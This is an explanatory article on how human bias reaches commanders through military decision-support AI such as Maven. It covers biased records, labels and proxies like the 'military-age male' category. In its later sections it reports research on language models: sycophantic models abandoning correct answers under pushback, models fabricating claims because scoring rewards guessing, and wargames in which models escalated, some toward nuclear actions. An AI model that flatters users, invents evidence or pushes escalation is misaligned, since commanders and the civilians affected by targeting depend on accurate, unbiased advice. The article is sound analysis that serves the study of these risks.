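# Human Bias in Military Decision-Support AI: How Inherited Errors Reach Commanders

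## What military decision-support systems do and what bias means in them

A military decision-support system is software that provides analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person and leaves the formal decision to them. Armed forces use these systems to sort intelligence, propose targets, match weapons to targets and draft plans. The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System; Ukraine has Delta, and Israel has Gospel and Lavender. All of them use material that people produced, such as intelligence reports, labelled images and databases of sites. If that material contains a prejudice, a bad assumption or a mistake, the software can repeat it, and a commander may read it as a finding.

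Armed forces have used computerised aids in decisions about force for decades, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024). The older programs follow fixed rules. For example, an officer enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and a formula calculates its range. The same inputs always give the same result, and an officer who doubts it can check the formula and the two numbers. The newer systems contain models that engineers fit to statistical patterns in large bodies of data. It is often hard for anyone to follow how these models get from input to output, so an officer who doubts a result cannot check it in the same way.

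A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person must act on its output before a strike happens. Blanchard and Bruun's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the common definition of an autonomous weapon: a weapon system that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without human intervention. The software in the two may be much the same, since an image classifier can feed an analyst's screen or a missile's guidance.

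Some systems are close to the line between supporting decisions and acting automatically. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that the Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles automatically once operators switched that mode on. After a human approves a target, Maven automatically sends the target data and fire orders to the artillery. The human decision is then the approval, and its value depends on what the approver knew and could check. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement, and they find many instances in which the software appears to weaken it.

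### From a detection to a plan

A targeting cycle is the sequence of steps by which a military finds, checks, approves, strikes and afterwards assesses targets. Software can take part in every step. In simplified form the exchange between system and staff runs like this:

| Step | What the system receives | What it hands to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications | A detection: a marked object with a label and a score |
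| Check | The detection, older intelligence reports, database entries on the site | A summary of what the object or person appears to be |
| Nominate and rank | Proposed targets and the commander's priorities | A ranked list |
| Match | The list, stocks of weapons, positions of units and aircraft | A suggested pairing of target, weapon and unit |
| Approve | The results of the earlier steps | A short brief, on which the commander decides |
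| Strike | The commander's approval | A formatted order for the unit that will fire |
| Assess | Images and mission reports from after the strike | An estimate of the damage, which feeds the next list |

Suppose the score in the first row is 0.87, for a vehicle in a drone image that a model has marked as a rocket launcher. The score measures how well the image fits patterns the model learned from examples labelled by people. It equals the probability that the vehicle is a launcher only if someone has tested the model's scores against known outcomes, in conditions like the present ones, and found that they match. People also choose the confidence threshold, the score above which staff treat an output as worth acting on. By the time the vehicle appears on a ranked list, the score may no longer be shown, so the commander may see only a name and a priority.

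A target nomination is a proposal that a person or object be considered for attack. In American air campaigns, it is part of the joint air tasking cycle, a formal process that takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions. In the timetable Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give, staff spend the first 12 hours turning guidance into a directive and the next 24 developing and nominating targets to produce a prioritised list. They begin choosing weapons and allotting aircraft before the list is finished, and continue until 18 hours before execution. Writing the order that tasks every flight takes another six hours.

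In recent practice, staff have done most of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, which different commands struggle to keep consistent. Mismatched versions could lead to harm to civilians or friendly troops. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no AI system that runs this whole cycle today, and they propose one modeled on what Maven already does for the Army's artillery.

Decision-support systems can also help with planning, which covers more than single targets. A staff takes the commander's aim, works out several candidate plans, called courses of action, and compares them so that the commander can choose. The system receives the aim, the state of friendly forces and supplies, and intelligence on the enemy, and returns a draft. For the commander of a whole theatre, it might flag unusual enemy behaviour, assess the risk and suggest ways to deter it. Such a draft is harder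 to check than a detection because an analyst can look again at the image of a vehicle, but there is no image to check for an assumption about how an enemy will respond. Readers may also overlook the assumption if the draft is fluently written.

### Maven and its language model

Maven began in 2017 under Drew Cukor, a colonel in the US Marines. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees revolted, and the data company Palantir became the main supplier, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but two years later the system was central to the corps' targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the system had 20,000 active users by 2025, citing the director of the US agency for satellite intelligence, and that every US combatant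 command had licences by early 2026.

They also list what such a system can take in: sensor reports, position tracking, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, logistics figures, orders and briefings, as well as less traditional material such as social media feeds, purchased commercial data and military chat. Much of this is text that somebody typed in a hurry. The Army's reports on ammunition stocks, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would like to see included in Maven, have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The output depends on the user. An air defender sees airborne objects that might pose a threat and the units able to intercept them. A corps artillery officer sees likely threats in order of priority and a suggestion of who should fire.

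The most repeated claim about Maven is that a 20-person team in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison, from a 2024 analysis by the Georgetown centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, measures labour and does not include either team's rate of wrong nominations. Sensors and networks also changed in the 19 years between the two teams. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports a similar claim about planning time by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He says a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks to plan and now takes one person four hours. Sankar is describing his own company's product, and his claim does not cover accuracy either.

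During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven ran with Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. Such models learn from vast amounts of human writing and produce text in response to requests, and many can also interpret images. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy journal, the combination helped generate and prioritise targets at an unprecedented pace.

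According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts organised satellite imagery and drone footage in Maven, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. The report also said officials frequently used the technology for the one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, but that detail came from one person who had watched a Palantir demonstration. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. The general account is better supported, because Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) also reported that Anthropic's products were used in the Iran operations. Claude's role in any particular strike is much less clear. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether it had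 played one in the American strike on a school in Minab.

The Pentagon says its arrangement with Anthropic is over. Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing the company's tools. In early March, the department formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Fortune (2026) reported.

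Accounts of when Claude left Maven conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and said the department was still using it in the week before 5 October, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped. Sankar has since said the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and openly published models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

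A California judge ruled for Anthropic in August, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court to deny Anthropic a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

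The change of supplier matters less to the quality of the advice than the dispute might suggest, because a new model may make different mistakes but still uses the same imagery and records. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but Vincent quotes no comparison of their accuracy.

### Skew, unfairness and plain error

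People who argue about bias in these systems often mean different things by the word. Blanchard and Bruun found no agreed definition among researchers or the governments that discuss military AI, and they distinguish two uses.

In its neutral sense, bias means any skew of a system towards a characteristic, an environment or a behaviour. For example, a self-driving car that learns from London data performs better in London. Such a skew need not be a fault, and engineers sometimes introduce one on purpose because it improves performance on the task. It becomes a problem when the car is used somewhere different, such as Lagos.

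In the value-laden usage, bias is unfair treatment of people. The system performs worse for some groups, often along lines of gender, age or ethnicity, because of unequal practices in society rather than an incidental technical fault. Researchers who worry about discrimination tend to use this second sense, while those who worry about reliability tend to use the first. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that governments build on the second, because the states that raise the subject share a concern about fairness. Even the Pentagon promises, in its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, to take steps against "unintended bias". Blanchard and Bruun's definition covers skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class.

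One fault can fit both descriptions. Blanchard and Bruun imagine a system meant to recognise buildings protected by international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. All its examples of civilian buildings, such as churches, follow Western styles. This is a statistical skew towards one kind of architecture, and it also leaves people who worship in other kinds of building less protected from attack.

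Neither usage describes ordinary human error well. Suppose an analyst correctly records a building in a database as a barracks. The soldiers leave, a clinic moves in, and nobody updates the entry. Years later, a decision-support system uses that entry and presents the building as a military site. The mistake comes from the outdated entry, not from a skew in the model towards barracks or from anyone's prejudice against the patients, and the software may have worked as its designers intended.

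Inherited bias here means a systematic skew that comes from the human choices, records or writing behind a system, so a single outdated database entry does not count. But if an organisation readily adds military sites to its database and seldom reviews them, its errors will accumulate in one direction, because buildings will stay listed as military long after their use has changed. A system that draws on the database will be skewed the same way.

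Each of these faults needs a different check. Testers can find a neutral skew by comparing a system's accuracy across terrains, seasons or sensors. They can find unfair treatment by comparing its errors across groups of people and asking whether anything justifies the difference. A system could pass both tests and still present the clinic as a barracks, an error someone can catch only by looking at the building or at evidence newer than the entry.

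The clinic's entry is also misinformation, which is false or misleading information that people pass on without intent to deceive. Disinformation is deliberate, as when an enemy plants a false report of troop movements on social media, knowing that military systems collect such posts. An analyst who believes the report and forwards it spreads misinformation. The output on the screen can look the same in either case, but the remedy depends on the intent of the people who supplied the information, because careful record-keeping can reduce honest mistakes, while an adversary will adapt to it.

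Automation bias is the tendency of people who read the output to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that is right, or more reliable than the alternative. Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means following advice as much as its accuracy in the task at hand justifies. An officer who approves a strike on the clinic because the system listed it may show automation bias. Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly if an officer who has seen that mistake then ignores the system's correct warning that another building is a school.

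Proponents of these systems expect faster and more consistent decisions than an unaided staff makes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could find patterns people miss and run without rest. They note that large staffs with rigorous procedures have made serious errors without it, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Critics expect the systems to repeat human errors, give them the authority of a machine, and leave readers less time to question them. The War on the Rocks essay calculates that the widely cited pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours in the Iran war leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure probably overstates the haste, because it assumes that decisions are made one at a time, whereas staffs work in parallel and prepare many targets long in advance. However, target files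 prepared long in advance have also had more time to go out of date. The essay still proposes using AI to challenge targeting recommendations as they arise. Both sides accept that unaided staffs make grave mistakes, but they disagree about whether the officer who approves a recommendation will have enough time, and enough evidence from outside the system, to catch a mistake.

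## How human assumptions enter the data, labels and categories

Blanchard and Bruun trace bias in military AI to the society the records come from, the people who process the data and design the model, and the circumstances in which a military uses the finished system. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by their institute, SIPRI, in 2025, keeps these three sources and adds examples from a Stockholm workshop where 15 experts worked through hypothetical cases. The examples help show how a fault could arise, but not how often it does. Blanchard and Bruun call the humanitarian consequences of bias in military AI a relatively underexplored topic, and the firmest measurements come from civilian software.

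### Society: who is in the records

The simplest fault is a sample that leaves people out. If the training images include hardly anyone in a wheelchair, a system that counts civilians near a target may fail to detect wheelchair users and give the commander too low a count. A sample can also contain too much of one thing. Software that estimates a weapon's effects may use the male body as the standard and so misjudge the harm to other people. Surrender presents both problems. It is rare, so data sets contain few examples of it, and the gesture varies between cultures. Participants in the SIPRI workshop warned that a system which recognises only two arms raised above the head could miss people who surrender in another way.

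Face software provides the best-known measurements of this fault. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products for a 2019 paper, the highest error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17 percent, and the other two companies' rates were below 5 percent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms the same year. It found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed very small differences. Developers can therefore shrink such a gap once somebody measures it. These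 tests give only indirect evidence of a similar gap in targeting systems, whose pictures come from drones and satellites and seldom show a face.

A complete set of records can mislead as well. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a list of terrorist cells that a military has attacked in a region. The list may be accurate, but if the military watched certain places or groups more closely than others, it found more cells there and attacked them more often, so the list partly reflects where the military looked.

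The effect can be large and lasting. In an invented example, two districts have the same number of residents and the same number of fighters, but an army watches District A for three times as many hours as District B.

| One month of surveillance (invented figures) | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fighters who live there | 100 | 100 |
| Hours of surveillance | 600 | 200 |
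| Fighters found | 60 | 20 |
| Share of residents recorded as fighters | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| True share | 1% | 1% |

A model trained on these records would rate a resident of District A as three times as likely to be a fighter as a resident of District B, although the true chance is the same in both districts.

Now suppose the staff allot the next month's 800 hours in proportion to the records. District A accounts for three quarters of the finds (60 of 80), so it gets 600 hours again and District B gets 200. If the number of fighters stays the same, and every ten hours of watching finds one fighter in either district, the second month also yields 60 and 20. If District A starts with a share *s* of the hours, it produces a share *s* of the finds and receives a share *s* of the next month's hours, so a nine-to-one split would persist in the same way. More months of data don't correct the false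 ratio, but they make it look better established.

If the commander instead sends all 800 hours to the district with more finds, the second month adds 80 fighters to District A's record and none to District B's, and the total ratio rises to seven to one. If additional hours in a closely watched district turn up fewer and fewer new fighters, the ratio slowly shrinks. The staff could also correct the ratio at once by dividing each district's finds by its hours, which gives one fighter per ten hours in both. To do that, they need a log of how many hours the sensors spent on each district, which a list of past targets does not contain.

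Predictive policing, in which software uses police records to suggest where officers should patrol, raises the same worry, but the evidence of racial profiling is mixed. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, a talk for the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, treats such profiling as built into the software. In 2018 P. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when officers followed an algorithm's map with days when they followed one drawn by police analysts. The share of arrests by ethnic group did not differ significantly. Two of the three researchers had a financial interest in a company selling the software, and the trial could not reveal a skew that the algorithm and the analysts shared. For military systems, Blanchard and Bruun point to a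 parallel in civilian criminal proceedings but offer no battlefield measurements.

### Development: labels, goals and proxies

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that a learning system has no written definition of a missile, only examples labelled as missiles. The labels therefore serve as the system's definition.

Such labels can be less certain than they appear in a database. For her doctoral thesis, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, Shoker (2018) interviewed veterans with experience of American drone operations. One, whom she calls Kris, described firing a missile for the first time. Colleagues had confirmed that the men on the screen were carrying weapons, and Kris was immediately ordered to fire. As far as Kris could tell, the men might have been carrying sticks. If an archivist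 later filed that video under "armed men" and an engineer added it to a training set, the label would not record Kris's doubt, and the model would learn that men with long objects on their shoulders belong in that category.

Random labelling errors partly cancel out across a large dataset, but errors in the same direction do not. Shoker also quotes an analyst who told The Guardian that colleagues would interpret anything typed into the crew's chat channel in the most hostile way. Labels drawn from such a channel would be biased towards threat. SIPRI describes a related fault, reporting bias, in which programmers emphasise some behaviours or outcomes over others and so distort the picture of the enemy or of civilian movement.

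The development team also decides how to measure a model's performance. In another invented example, 10 of 1,000 trucks carry rocket launchers. A model that labels every truck harmless is 99 percent accurate but finds no launchers, so the team cannot rely on accuracy alone. Of two better models, the first finds 9 launchers and wrongly flags 50 ordinary trucks, while the second finds 6 and wrongly flags 5. If the team counts a missed launcher as ten times as bad as a false positive, the first model gets 60 penalty points and the second 45, so the team chooses the second. If it counts a missed launcher as twenty times as bad, the totals are 70 and 85, and it chooses the first. With the same data, the choice depends on a judgement about how many ordinary drivers the army may put at risk to avoid missing one launcher. The commander may never learn that anyone made this judgement. The totals also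 do not show whether most of the 50 wrongly flagged trucks belong to one community.

Proxy indicators can also introduce errors. Fighters without uniforms look like everyone else, so developers rely on traits that they believe fighters share. Bruun and Bo, writing for the ICRC's blog on law and policy, give the example of prepaid phone cards, which a developer may take as a sign of enemy status without knowing that migrant workers in the area use them too. Groups of armed men might be fighters, but in some places they might equally be hunters or wedding guests. Proxies can also cause a system to miss civilians. If it uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present, it will undercount a neighbourhood where few people own phones.

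Classifying some buildings depends more on such guesses than classifying others. The SIPRI workshop compared a weapons store, which is military by nature, with a temporary command centre, which is military only because of how people use it. To recognise the command centre, a system has to interpret who comes and goes, and it might mistake a local religious gathering for enemy activity. Several participants concluded that the risk of bias rises as an assessment relies more on human behaviour and less on physical features.

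Shoker recounts a case from a 2016 Ars Technica article about SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that scored mobile phone users in Pakistan on about 80 properties, including their travel patterns. The program combined the results of many decision trees, a method called a random forest, and treated users who scored above a chosen threshold as terrorists. Among people who travelled between Peshawar and Lahore, Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, scored highest. His job involved interviewing insurgents, so his travel resembled theirs. The error is systematic because any reporter who covered insurgents in person would tend to score highly for the same reason. Shoker's account is second-hand and does not establish that the score alone ever led to a strike.

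### The military-age male

One clear military example of a proxy is much older than these models. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a drone strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. According to The Intercept (2014), the same article quoted CIA officials who were troubled by the practice, one of whom said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

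The category has no fixed age range. *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), notes that American doctrine does not define it. In unsecured parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require a biometric scan from any "fighting-age" male, which meant anyone from 15 to 70. Shoker puts the lower limit at 16. A commander had told Kris that boys became men at around 12. Another veteran told her that target descriptions never mentioned age, and that the crew assumed any boy in the area was old enough for war.

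The newspaper's report concerned how officials counted the dead, and it does not prove that crews could fire at any man they saw. In *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, Shoker (2020) acknowledges that US officials denied automatically assuming that military-age men were combatants. She argues that defence and intelligence staff nevertheless relied on assumptions about sex, age, religion and race when they interpreted what they saw.

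Those assumptions could have the most effect in signature strikes, where the attacker does not know who the person is and uses a pattern of behaviour as a proxy for taking part in hostilities. Personality strikes, by contrast, target a named individual. The government never published the criteria for signature strikes. *Military Age Males in US Drone Strikes*, by the charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), lists sex among the most important indicators, alongside travel, phone calls and location.

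Several of the people Shoker interviewed had learned that women in these societies stayed indoors, so they assumed that a figure outdoors was male. Being male and outdoors near a suspect already counted against him. Kris, who was unsure of the exact number, recalled that crews could strike once they were more than 45 percent sure that the people on screen were not civilians, but a veteran called Alex said that in 2010 a strike needed three separate messages that did not contradict each other. These recollections come from a few people using pseudonyms and cannot establish a general rule.

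The counting rule affected the reported number of civilian deaths. In 2016 the US government acknowledged between 64 and 116 civilian deaths from strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya between 2009 and 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which classes unarmed men as civilians, estimated between 380 and 801. Yet their minimum totals for everyone killed were close, at 2,436 and 2,753 respectively. Shoker attributes the gap in civilian deaths to the definition of a civilian. That probably explains much of it, but one of her interviewees also said that the American side considered local sources unreliable, so the two counts may also have relied on different evidence.

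A model could learn the rule without any engineer writing it down. Suppose, again with invented figures, that strikes kill 100 men, 70 fighters and 30 farmers. Nobody investigates the farmers, and the record lists 100 combatants. Engineers then use footage from before the strikes as examples of what combatants look like. The model learns whatever the 100 men had in common, which may be little more than looking like adult men in a group outdoors. When testers check it against the same records, it flags all 100 men and gets a perfect score. Thirty of those identifications are wrong, but the test cannot reveal this because its answer key follows the same rule as the training data. The commander would then receive the model's confident identifications along with a good test result.

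Shoker presents this as a risk for future systems and does not claim to have found a model that learned the rule this way. The human practice is well documented, but the idea that it carries over into software is an inference, though a reasonable one where a military trains models on its own strike records.

### Why deleting the column does not help

Removing sex, age and ethnicity from the data usually does not eliminate the pattern, because other columns contain much of the same information.

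In the earlier example of two districts, nine in ten residents of District A belong to one ethnic group, as do one in ten residents of District B. The engineers delete ethnicity from the data but keep the district. The model gives each resident of A a score of 0.6 percent and each resident of B a score of 0.2 percent, so the average score is 0.56 percent for that ethnic group and 0.24 percent for everyone else. The group looks more than twice as dangerous, even though fighters are equally common in every group and the model never received anyone's ethnicity. If the engineers delete the district as well, language, phone network or place of worship may still act as a proxy for ethnicity.

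Sex is even harder to remove from video. Shoker's interviewees said they could tell men from women by their clothing and gait, even when a man wore women's clothes. A model trained on the same footage can use the same cues, even if the database omits sex. In the strike records above, the assumption about men is part of the label "combatant", and deleting that label would mean discarding the examples.

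A civilian example shows that risk scores can differ by race even when no question is about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. As Shoker notes, none of its 137 questions was about race, yet ProPublica found the results biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were far more likely to have received a high score. The company replied that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Statisticians then showed that when recorded reoffending differs between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards. Whether the racial difference is unfair therefore depends on which standard one accepts, and on whether arrest records measure crime or police attention.

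A team that deletes ethnicity from all its data cannot test whether the system makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, because testers need to know who belongs to each group.

### Use: a different place, a later date

The third source of bias appears only after the system is deployed. One form is what Blanchard and Bruun call transfer-context bias, such as the trouble a self-driving car trained in London would have in Lagos. Their military example is a threat-perception tool that learned from rural data and becomes inaccurate in a city. They report no measured failure of this kind, but people working without such a tool have had the same difficulty. Shoker's interviewees had a rule that women do not go outside, which they applied mostly to rural areas. In Iraqi cities they were more likely to encounter women in the street, so a model that had learned the rural rule would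 have been wrong there from the start.

Whether behaviour looks suspicious can also depend on the season. A veteran called Corey explained that Afghan farmers often worked their fields at night in summer, when the weather was better, so the crew held fire about half the time. In winter, night work looked suspicious. The crews knew the month, but a model trained mainly on winter footage, without information about the date or the harvest, might mark farmers working on summer nights as threats.

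War also changes the population a system is supposed to recognise and how people behave, which engineers call data drift. Civilians flee, roads close and people shop at different hours. SIPRI cites a rise in the share of people with disabilities from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during conflict, so a sample that was adequate before the war would under-represent them. Stale information can mislead even when no learning model is involved, as the outdated record behind the Minab strike shows.

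Enemies deliberately change their behavior to avoid detection. One of Shoker's interviewees said that militants knew others were listening to their mobile phones, so they switched to couriers. After such a change, a program that scores phone use will mostly score people who had no reason to hide. The ICRC expects such deception to make training data obsolete quickly.

Users can also bias a system that continues to learn from them. For example, an analyst might open every alert about a group of young men and dismiss alerts about lone drivers. The software then sends more alerts about groups of young men, and the analyst finds more that look suspicious and opens those too. After some months the ranking reflects one person's habits, and a new analyst would have no reason to suspect it.

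The usual remedy is to collect data continually from the place where the system will operate. Bruun and Bo support this but point out that the more closely the data fit a local population, the more information the military must gather about that population. In a war zone that means more surveillance, and if commanders direct it at the districts they already suspect, the extra data will repeat the existing skew in greater detail.

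### When a skew is wanted

Some governments and engineers object that not all bias is bad. Blanchard and Bruun describe disagreement about this in UN talks on autonomous weapons, where states have debated whether bias is wanted or unwanted, and intended or unintended. They cite interventions by the United States, South Korea and Austria in March 2024. The strongest example comes from SIPRI. A weapon programmed to attack a particular type of enemy tank is biased towards that tank, and nobody would want to remove that bias. The same is true of an analyst's software that ranks rocket launchers above delivery vans. A targeting system that didn't favour some targets over others would be useless, and the law of war requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians.

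The objection is right about the word "bias", but SIPRI replies that the complaint in these talks is about unfair treatment of people. The trait that a system favours needs a sound connection to being a lawful target. A tank's shape has that connection because armies build tanks to fight. Most 25-year-old men in a village are not fighting, so their age and sex lack it. Even if most fighters are young men, being a young man is very weak evidence of being a fighter. If a hypothetical village has 500 young men and 10 of them are fighters, a rule that flags all 500 finds all 10 fighters but is wrong about 490 of the 500 people it flags, or 98 percent.

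Intention is a poor test for separating useful skews from harmful ones. Acheson warns that a military could deliberately program a system to target people with certain markers, in which case the bias would not be a mistake. SIPRI's 2025 definition covers only systems that are *unintentionally* inclined against a group. Read literally, it would exclude a system whose makers had deliberately entered "male, over 16, near a suspect" as a criterion. Blanchard and Bruun's earlier definition would include that system, because it depends on whether the difference in treatment is unjustifiable.

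## How language models bring human leanings into planning

A language model can have leanings even if no one enters a criterion such as "male, over 16". These come from its training text, people's ratings of its answers, and the wording of a user's question. They matter most when a staff asks it what an enemy intends or what a commander could do about it.

### Training text and human ratings

A language model writes one piece of text at a time. During training, a program hides the next word of a passage, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the model to make the real word a little more likely. After enough repetitions, the predictions follow the patterns in the text. Suppose 70 of 100 passages about a country moving troops to its border go on to describe an attack. A model trained on them will continue a similar passage with an attack about 70 percent of the time.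 But historians write far more about mobilisations that led to war than about those that did not, so the real rate could be 5 percent. The list of terrorist cells had the same fault, because it partly reflected where a military had looked.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suspect that language models pick up a leaning toward escalation from international relations scholars, who write mostly about how conflicts escalate and less about how they de-escalate. They did not test the idea. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) similarly guesses that models are influenced by Cold War strategists, many of whom wrote about small nuclear weapons as usable. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot easily check either suggestion.

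Developers then adjust the model using human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns from their choices how to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

Training a model on human ratings can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that 60 percent of the time, raters choosing between two equally good answers pick the one that agrees with the user, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a common version of the method, training to completion multiplies the model's odds of giving the agreeable answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/β, where β is a setting the developer uses to limit how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 58, so a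 model that used to give the two answers equally often would give the agreeable one 98 percent of the time. Real training usually stops short of that point.

Raters seem to prefer answers that agree with the user's views. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that such agreement was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

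### A loaded question

The remaining influence comes from the user. In an invented example, an intelligence staff has three reports: a brigade has moved fuel trucks and bridging equipment to a river, its government has announced an annual river-crossing exercise for the same week, and observers watching the brigade's ammunition depots have seen nothing leave.

An officer who expects an attack types, "Summarise the evidence that the brigade is preparing to attack across the river." The model replies that the brigade has brought fuel and bridging equipment forward, and that both are consistent with preparations for an assault. The reply is accurate, but it leaves out the evidence against an attack, such as the exercise and the quiet depots, because the officer asked only for evidence of one. If the officer pastes the reply into a brief under the heading "AI assessment", the commander will mistake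 the officer's suspicion for analysis.

A fact-check would find no errors in this reply, but the officer could expose the problem by asking for the evidence that the brigade is only exercising. If the model summarizes that evidence just as confidently, neither summary establishes what the brigade is doing. The officer could also have asked what might explain the three reports and what further observation would distinguish between those explanations.

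Ordinary requests can contain assumptions too. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025), who favour using these models, imagine an officer at US European Command who gives one the latest data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. Here the assumption is that the movements call for deterrence. Elbaum and Panter also write that models can generate ideas "without human bias or emotion", which is hard to reconcile with how developers train them.

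### Sycophancy and fabrication

In the river example, the model answered the question as the officer put it. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A sycophantic model might first give an exercise as the most likely explanation, then withdraw that answer when the officer objects without offering new evidence.

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the assistants they tested. The most extreme case was Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, which wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when users questioned its answers and asked whether it was sure. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way to the user in 58 percent of cases. Usually they changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in about 15 percent of all cases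 they ended up with a wrong answer. Because users are sometimes right, a model that never gave way would also be a poor adviser.

Models also fabricate claims that have no basis in their sources or in fact. In the river example, the model might cite a fourth report that doesn't exist. Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), attribute this partly to the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 30 percent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know." If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average, and "I don't know" would score higher.

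OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models that same year. On a set of short factual questions, they gave similar shares of correct answers, 24 percent for o4-mini and 22 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini got 75 percent wrong and declined to answer 1 percent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26 percent wrong and declined to answer 52 percent. A staff that looked only at the share of correct answers would slightly prefer o4-mini, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

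None of these three measurements used military or intelligence tasks, and the models tested are no longer new. The results show that both faults vary a great deal between models, but not how often either would occur in an intelligence summary. An invented detail would also be harder to spot when a model reconciles five conflicting reports than when it answers a question with a short published answer.

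### The first wargames

Researchers have studied how language models handle military and diplomatic questions mainly by having them play wargames. Rivera and colleagues built a world of eight fictional nations, loosely based on real ones, and had the same language model run all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues told the model that the actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. They tested five models in three opening situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack), with ten simulations of each combination, or 150 in all.

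The researchers scored each action on a scale from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any of the three situations. Average scores were higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest rise in the neutral situation, from 10.15 to 26.02. In some simulations, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps.

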